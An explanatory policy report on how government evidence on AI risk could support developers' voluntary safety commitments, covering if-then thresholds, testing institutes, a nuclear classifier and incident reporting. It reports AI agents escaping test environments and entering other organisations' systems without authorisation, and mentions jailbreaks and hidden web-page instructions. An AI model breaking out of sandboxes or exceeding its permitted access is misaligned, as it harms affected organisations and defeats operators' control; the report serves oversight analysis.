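# Can government evidence on AI risk support developers' voluntary safety commitments?

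## What are voluntary AI safety commitments, and what evidence do they need?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are promises that AI developers make, without being legally required to, about how they will test, protect and release their models. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing models. A developer may promise, for example, to test whether a new model can help someone build a biological weapon, to guard the model against theft, or to delay its release until adequate safeguards are ready. Since 2023, governments have persuaded groups of companies to make such promises together, and several companies have written longer policies of their own.

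A company that promises to add safeguards once its model becomes dangerous enough may be badly placed to judge when that happens. It can measure what the model does, but the danger also depends on how many people would try to misuse it and how far they would get. Intelligence services, weapons laboratories and other public bodies hold some of the best information on those questions, so evidence from governments might make voluntary promises more precise and better founded.

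### From the 2023 pledges to the 2026 Accord

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information on risks with one another and with governments, according to that day's fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text of the pledges, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), commits the companies to red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and to examining whether a model lowers the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons, helps to find and exploit software flaws, or can copy itself. The pledges applied only to models more powerful overall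 than any then released, and the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

The seven companies did not say what test result would lead them to hold a model back, and the administration did not say what information it would give the companies.

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments that addressed when they would refrain from developing or deploying a model. They included all seven companies from 2023. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) also lists Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, xAI, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

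Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The company would use the framework to set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Companies would define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they had decided on them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The two governments added that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

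Governments thus had a role both when a company set its risk threshold and when it assessed a model against that threshold, since the companies also agreed to consider test results from their home governments. The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies both roles, however, so in practice each company decides how much government evidence to seek and how much weight to give it. A company may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

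At the Seoul summit, twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Six months later, on its first anniversary, the UK's AI Safety Institute said it was still working with industry and other countries to "flesh out specific thresholds". Companies therefore had to write their first frameworks before any shared thresholds existed.

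The latest collective promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. (President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives who signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

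The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. (The statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the September reports have xAI.)

| What each company agreed to have | Date set on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into other systems | Minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027 |
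| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | A meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

The companies are also to announce a "roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by 31 December, according to the White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The January commitment is therefore narrower than it sounds, because a company could arguably meet it with a written standard while some of the technical controls were still only planned.

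The concern with hacking follows several recent incidents. Mascellino recounts four that Anthropic had reported, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. However, the signatories promised less than the Seoul companies had about when a model is too dangerous to release. None of the Accord's four layers contains a threshold or names a public body. The Accord also has no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company's auditor will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes from the document. Because the company decides what is intended, an auditor could certify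 that an alarm works without asking whether the company had set it at the right level of danger.

The Accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. For now, they have promised to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves, so the minimum standards and the evidence that will inform them are still undecided.

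### How an if-then commitment works

At Seoul, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some developers had frameworks before the summit: OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of its own on 18 December 2023, and Anthropic had published one earlier that year. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes how a company states in advance the level of capability at which continuing without more protection would be too dangerous. The company commits to adding that protection when a model reaches the level, and to stopping further development and release if the protection is insufficient. This is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place.

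One example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This second version of the policy dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still invoked the framework in 2026 when it prepared for Astra, a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

OpenAI first names the capabilities it tracks, which fall into three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if its harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. This step already requires evidence, because nobody can call a harm plausible without a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and with what result.

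OpenAI calls its thresholds for each area High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could enable novices to create biological or chemical threats. The most direct test is an uplift study, which measures how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already have. The AI Safety Institute, which runs such studies, likens them to randomised controlled trials. Representative users, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, attempt a task with AI, and researchers measure whether it helped them. Researchers can also use two quicker methods, though these provide less evidence of what a novice would manage alone. An automated benchmark tests a model on hundreds of questions, and in red-teaming an expert on the threat works through a scenario with the model.

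In an if-then commitment, the safeguards are the "then". When a model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI applies misuse protections and security controls to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the new version strengthens the requirements for meeting that standard. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests, working with outside experts and adding security controls. It began this work before any model had clearly crossed the threshold, which is sensible when the measurement is uncertain.

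Outsiders have found it hard to tell where OpenAI's High threshold lies, and the 2025 rewrite of the Preparedness Framework evidently did not settle the matter. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the threshold in biology and chemistry could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. It also describes the level of assurance that safeguards must provide against misuse as very unclear. Pistillo had collected similar criticism of the original version, which used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", because reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully" meant.

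The British science department has proposed a standard that thresholds of this kind do not meet. Under that standard, as Pistillo reports it, a company should tie each threshold to specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. If three in ten novices completed a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help and none did without it, two careful readers could accept those results and still disagree about whether the model had met the High threshold.

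Pistillo proposes a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model would need to perform the dangerous task. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would draw up the list, and every company would test for the same skills. That would make the tests easier to compare and easier for outsiders to check. It would not show how much danger each skill adds, because that depends on which steps real attackers fail at today and which they can already manage.

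### What a developer must know to set a threshold

Capability levels, in Pistillo's description, serve as a proxy for risk. The choice is understandable, since a company can measure capability in its own offices. Yet a threshold is only as good as the assumptions that connect the capability to the harm, and a simplified calculation brings them into view. For one kind of misuse, the harm that a model adds in a year is roughly

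*N* × (1 − *s*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *s* is the share of attempts in which safeguards stop the attacker from getting the model's help, *p*₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with existing tools, *p*₁ is the chance that it succeeds with the model's help, and *H* is the harm from each success. A developer has to know five things to estimate these values.

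- **Who would misuse the model.** A state weapons programme has its own experts, so for many tasks *p*₀ is already high and a model changes little. A novice starts near zero and fails at steps that an expert would hardly notice. A test on one group may reveal very little about the other.
- **How often they try.** Failed and abandoned plots leave few public traces, and a company sees only the attempts that pass through its own service and that it recognises.
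- **How much the model helps.** This is the uplift, *p*₁ − *p*₀, and the part that companies are best equipped to measure. Even here a trial generally uses a safe substitute for the real task, and someone has to judge how close the substitute comes.
- **How bad the result would be.** A fraud and an epidemic differ by many orders of magnitude, and for the worst outcomes there is little history from which to estimate *H*.
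- **How well the safeguards hold.** Attackers adapt, so a value of *s* from before release may not last.

An invented example shows how much risk can depend on factors that a laboratory test leaves out. Suppose 200 people a year attempt some attack, and a model raises their chance of success by half a percentage point. Without safeguards, that means one additional success a year. If safeguards hold in nine attempts out of ten, it means one every ten years. If only 20 people a year try, with the same uplift result and safeguards, it means one every hundred years. A company might reasonably accept one additional success a century but not one a year, even though the model is the same. The calculation also ignores the possibility that a capable model tempts more people to try, in which case the number who try, *N*, depends on the release.

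A developer can set a threshold by naming a capability, without estimating any of this. The Seoul text permits that, along with thresholds based on estimates of risk, on safeguards or on the setting in which people use the model. But a capability threshold still rests on a guess about the same quantities. Nobody outside the company can examine that guess, and two companies that guess differently will treat similar models differently. Several of the researchers Pistillo cites want explicit quantitative risk thresholds for this reason. Those would be easier to check, but they would expose how weak the available figures for *N* and *H* are, and a precise number based on poor inputs may deserve less trust than a loose description.

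Developers may need less of this knowledge in advance than the formula implies. AI Lab Watch considers biological, chemical and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse occurs, and the company could then withdraw the model. This seems right for many kinds of cybercrime, and it makes prompt incident reports more valuable than elaborate forecasts. The argument is weaker where the first successful misuse could be catastrophic, as with a transmissible pathogen. It also fails for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall them.

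### The British and American testing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the first publicly backed body of its kind, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (2025). It took its current name on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and the institute will not work on bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible said the institute's work would not change. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, but it does not certify models as safe. It has worked with companies including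 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Its American counterpart sits within NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents the change as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security". Since autumn 2026 the body has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its tasks have hardly changed since Lutnick's reform. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity,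 biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and with the intelligence agencies, which may give it access to information that no developer has.

### When government evidence is usable

Evidence from such bodies can support a commitment only if it reaches developers in time. A company needs this evidence when it writes a threshold and again when it decides whether a model has crossed one. The evidence lag is the time between when a risk is measured and when a developer can use the result. If a result arrives late, a company may still tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. Information that arrives after 31 January 2027 will be too late for the Accord's first minimum standards.

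The evidence must also be clear enough to act on. CNA reports that at the meeting of 3 December, the task force and the companies reiterated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies bearing on cryptography (the techniques that keep data and communications secret) "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment came promptly and may well be correct, but a developer cannot tell from it alone which discovery would change it, or how close the developer's next model is to making one. Secrecy explains some of the vagueness that developers and the public encounter, since UK AISI cannot publish all its results when they contain sensitive material. But a government can share a finding with a company in confidence. Even then, the company needs to know which model the testers used, on what task, with what kind of user and against what comparison, and how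 the result bears on the company's own threshold.

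## What can governments know about AI risk that developers cannot?

A developer can learn little from its own tests about how many people want to misuse its model, which steps existing weapons projects fail at, or what recently went wrong at a competitor. Governments can learn some of this from intelligence, weapons laboratories and the reports of many companies. Companies also have reasons to look for less of this information than society needs, even when they could find it themselves.

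### Why companies produce too little risk evidence

Risk evidence is expensive to produce, but any number of developers can use the same finding, and once it is published, it is hard to stop others from using it. Economists call this kind of good a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it. Suppose a large trial of what novices can do in a laboratory costs $10 million and would save each of six developers $3 million, because each could drop safeguards it doesn't need and strengthen the ones it does. Together the six would gain $18 million, but no single company would gain enough to pay for the trial, and each would rather wait for another to run it. The public has even more at stake, since most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on people who don't deal with any of the six.

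A company may also prefer to keep quiet about what it already knows. If it publishes evidence that its model could help a criminal, it may frighten customers and attract regulators' attention, while its competitors get a free warning about their own models.

This argument shows that the evidence should be funded collectively, but not necessarily by a government. Developers already share some of it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, the Forum's exchanges cover flaws in models, threats from people who try to steal or tamper with them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reciprocity rule to discourage free-riding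 on such arrangements. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from the others, and commercially sensitive details, such as how a company trains its models, would go only to governments.

Reciprocity gives companies a reason to take part, but a developer that contributes nothing also misses the warnings, even though its model could do as much damage as anyone else's. A government would want to warn that developer anyway. It can also pay for research out of taxes and publish bad news about a product without losing sales. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) suggested that the new institute could act as a trusted intermediary between firms, because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can tell one another.

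The case for public supply is stronger when the information is secret. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act keeps the design of nuclear weapons secret unless the government decides to release it, so a company cannot simply commission the research. The British paper went further and claimed that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. That is close to the truth for nuclear weapons but too sweeping as a general claim. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in published papers, and in cybersecurity private firms are often the first to see an attack.

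### What developers know better than any agency

Kolt and colleagues start instead from the information that governments lack. Developers have most of the information about their own systems, and governments need reports from them to understand the technology at all. A developer can examine a model throughout training, long before an agency sees it, and can watch how people use it after release.

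Anthropic's 2026 account of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, gives an idea of how much a company can find out. The company tested several versions, including an early one from which it had removed the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. A panel of experts in biological and chemical defence then tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. They scored its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. On two automated tasks about acquiring and designing viruses, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

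Some of the most useful findings were about the model's mistakes. It made scaling errors of an order of magnitude and presented guesses about yields and doses as real figures. People who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while people who didn't carried them forward. An intelligence service with excellent sources on terrorist groups would learn this only by testing the model or hearing from the developer.

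Even with these results, Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic treated the model as though it had reached the threshold and applied the corresponding safeguards.

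Caution of this kind makes government evidence less necessary, because a company that adds safeguards whenever it is in doubt doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. But it also burdens legitimate users, including scientists. Anthropic also restricted access to some of the model's abilities in dual-use biology (research that could serve medicine or weapons), although it had concluded that the model fell short of the higher threshold. Evidence about real attackers could show that the restriction is worth the burden, or that the company could safely loosen it.

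### When the number of attackers decides the matter

Part of the earlier risk formula is enough to show where a developer's own tests run out. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves safeguards aside:

extra successful attacks a year = attempts a year × rise in the chance of success

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, from 1% to 3%. It has promised to add safeguards if it expects the model to cause at least 0.1 extra successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. If there are 2 attempts a year, the model adds 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 successes, and the developer doesn't have to act. With the same model and test result, 20 attempts a year would add 0.4 successes, four times the threshold, and the developer would have to add safeguards.

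The developer's measurement is uncertain too, so the table also shows what happens if the true rise is half or twice what it measured.

| Attempts a year | Rise of 1 point | Rise of 2 points | Rise of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With 2 attempts a year, the model stays below the threshold even if the company has underestimated the rise by half. With 20, it is over the threshold in every column. Better measurements of the model would therefore help less than a rough idea of how many people are trying. They would also be expensive, because researchers would need about 760 people in each group of a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level.

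Given the measured rise, the company reaches its threshold at five attempts a year, so it only needs to know whether there are at least that many. Perhaps only intelligence agencies can tell, and an agency might be able to give the company the answer in confidence without revealing a source or a suspect.

The answer may still be wrong, because an agency can count only the plots it detects. Suppose it knows of two attempts last year. If it detects every plot, the true number is two, but if it detects one in ten, the true number is around 20. The same intelligence file could therefore fit both cases in the example, and the agency may have no good way to tell how many plots it misses. Agencies can also be confidently wrong. In October 2002 the US intelligence community judged with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no such stockpiles after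 the invasion.

An uncertain estimate can still be enough to act on. If an agency puts the number between 8 and 40, the whole range is above five, and the company should act. If the range is 2 to 20, the estimate doesn't settle the question, and the company has to decide how much risk to accept while it remains open. The company can make that decision better if the agency gives its range and some account of what it might be missing, along with its best guess.

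### Nuclear secrets and the TRAINS Taskforce

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024 to see whether people could use them to help develop weapons. It tested Claude 3 Sonnet first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later. Anthropic believed the testing was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

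The NNSA had to keep weapons information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they worked within both limits. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA staff listed indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company. Anthropic turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To test the classifier without using real conversations, the company generated artificial prompts from examples the NNSA had supplied. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

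In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic used a little over 300 prompts, so only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of those 80. Among real users, harmless conversations about nuclear subjects vastly outnumber dangerous ones. When Anthropic applied the classifier to a share of real traffic, it flagged some innocent conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the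 news. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, considers the project security theatre. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude was not trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a strong objection to any claim that the classifier has stopped someone from getting a bomb, for which Anthropic offers no evidence. It is a weaker objection to using the classifier to detect people who ask for help with a weapon. They may be worth noticing even if the chatbot has no secret information, and a model might still save them time by putting together public information.

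Anthropic received a list of warning signs and expert judgements on its test labels, which improved its safeguards. Anthropic did not learn from them how many people seek such help or how much a model would help them, and it published the classifier's accuracy without the NNSA's conclusion on how dangerous the models were. The work therefore helped with the safeguards that an if-then commitment promises, but the public learned little about whether the models were dangerous enough to require them. The arrangement may still be worthwhile for the industry, because one agency's list could serve every developer. Anthropic said that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that others could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

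Such partnerships also depend on relations between the company and the government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. President Trump then ordered a review. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* reports that an NNSA spokesperson confirmed the Energy Department was examining all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a judge in California sided with Anthropic in August against the broader federal restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company in September.

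The TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce is an attempt to make expertise like the NNSA's available to more than one developer. The US centre set it up in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), specialists from across government may take part in the centre's evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Developers often provide versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

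This arrangement saves a company from having to find the right expert in each department and persuade that person to look at its model. NIST mentions shared information and voluntary improvements to products, but it doesn't say whether a developer receives a written result, a briefing or only a general warning, or whether the feedback ever includes estimates of how many attackers there are. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but a company that wants to apply a threshold like the one in the example needs an estimate of the number of attackers as well as the test.

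### What pooled incident reports could show

Some evidence of AI risk is scattered across developers until somebody collects it. If one company bans an attacker, the attacker may continue with another company's model, and each company sees only part of the plan. Rare failures are also easy for a single developer to overlook. Suppose that each of six developers has a serious near-miss with an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) about once every two years. Each developer would have a 61% chance of seeing none in a given year, and it might conclude that its controls work. An agency that received reports from all six would see about three a year and could look for a common cause.

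On 16 October 2026 the US centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the three that concern reporting. A company should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised and meet any legal duty to report. It should then voluntarily tell the US centre and the NSA about the AI side of the incident, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. It should also share information with the public where appropriate, "as early as feasible" in The Vanguard USA's version.

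The agencies defined the events they want reported, which should make reports from different companies easier to compare. An "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) is one in which an agent took significant actions that nobody had instructed, and these compromised the rules or security measures its operator had imposed. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Near-miss reports matter because, as Kolt and colleagues point out, a database limited to actual harm leaves out the warnings that come before it.

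If an outsider tricks an agent into an attack, for example with instructions hidden in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it is not in itself a control incident under this definition. Developers could therefore learn a good deal from reports under the October practices about how agents escape their limits. They would learn little about how many criminals or terrorists try to use a model, which is the number missing from the worked example.

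The government's next scheme may cover more. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump appointed in October 2026 to oversee federal policy on AI, plans a system through which companies would notify it of breaches, to be built by Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the system should give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Counting serious jailbreaks across companies would be a step towards estimating how many are attempted. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, which is twelve days after the deadline for the Accord's minimum standards.

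Its leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", though their first meeting did not cover any new rules. The Vanguard USA notes that a Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

Some companies are already legally required to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. For instance, it covers loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, so an agent that entered another organisation's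 computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice suggests making the first report within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

### How late reports delay public evidence

All these deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access took place in June 2026, OpenAI found it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. The government therefore learned of the access 72 to 101 days after it happened, and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI discovered it.

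A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the last part of the delay. Under a 24-hour rule, the government would have known in August, still more than a month after the access. The earlier delay occurred because nobody at OpenAI had noticed the access, and a reporting duty cannot change that unless it also leads companies to monitor their agents better. Until September, the Australian government had nothing from the company to investigate or pass on, and other developers had no warning that their own agents might do something similar.

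The Medicare case seems fairly typical. Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI agents, collected 59 public reports of agents that took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure as 70 days. Only 12% of the cases included the exact model and version, and 24% included a full account of the root cause. Manifold has a commercial interest in alarming figures, but its list also leaves out any incidents that companies have kept to themselves.

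The victim of an incident may know about it before the developer does. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after that disclosure, and it identified the agents as its own five days later, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. In Britain and the EU, data-protection law already requires victims to report certain breaches of personal data, whether or not the attacker was human. An agency that matched these reports with those of developers could learn of an incident sooner than one that relied on developers alone, and could help a developer find out that its own agent had caused the damage.

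### The software-vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is to find flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which to fix first and coordinate the distribution of repairs. It is also to keep organisations from duplicating each other's searches.

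The order gave the agencies until 2 July 2026, and the White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. An official said it was needed because new models can discover flaws on a scale "that we have not seen before", as Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Someone has to sort through these discoveries, because if several AI systems find the same flaw in a popular program, its maintainers may get many duplicate reports. Many maintainers are volunteers with little time to check each one.

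At the launch, the administration had not named the companies involved, said which agency would run the clearinghouse from day to day, or explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The failure to explain data protection is a serious omission, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Companies also have no obligation to repair anything. FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system and national security at risk. Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability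 clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government had promised too much but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide which flaws to repair first.

Gold Eagle is relevant to voluntary commitments mainly because participants get something back. The American Bankers Association hopes that information about confirmed flaws and ways to deal with them will reach organisations of every size, including small local banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026). A bank can install a fix without knowing who found the flaw. An AI developer would need other information to judge its own model, such as how many of the confirmed flaws an AI system found, how severe they were, and how soon attackers exploited them. Gold Eagle's records could probably supply much of this, but section 2(d) doesn't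 call for it.

### Do pooled findings return to developers?

The NIST workshop slides distinguish information sharing, which goes in several directions, from incident reporting, which typically goes from industry to an authority. Most of the public schemes are for incident reporting. The October practices set out what companies should send to the US centre and the NSA, but National Law Review's summary of them mentions no promise that the agencies will combine the reports and share the results with companies. Stan likewise describes the task force's planned system as a way to warn the government. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to report incidents but does not require the AI Office to tell other developers what it has learned.

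California comes closest to regularly reporting findings back to developers. Starting in 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. An annual report may reveal trends, but it is too slow to warn a developer about a fault that could also appear in its next model. The Frontier Model Forum can warn its members much sooner, but it has no access to classified intelligence, and companies outside it may not receive its warnings.

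Kolt and colleagues describe a fuller arrangement, in which a developer would report a new danger both to the government and to other developers. The government could consult its own specialists, ask for more details and run further tests, while the other developers checked their models for the same danger and adjusted their safeguards. Part of this already happens under the October practices. When an agent damages someone else's systems, companies are asked to share the lessons with other developers and with suppliers of tests and infrastructure. But each company decides which lessons to share, and nobody is in a position to notice when several companies have had the same accident.

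Pooled reports would be more useful to developers if they included the number of agent runs and a description of the monitoring. Ten incidents at one company and two at another might mean that the first has worse controls, ran five times as many agents, or monitored them more closely. With the added information, an agency could estimate how often a failure occurs, and companies could compare that rate with their own thresholds. Companies are likely to resist giving this information to a body that might punish them. The NIST slides warn against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations, and a company that expects an investigation may well report fewer near-misses. So far, the task force has threatened companies that report late but has not said what protection it would give those that report early.

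## What have government tests found, and have developers acted on them?

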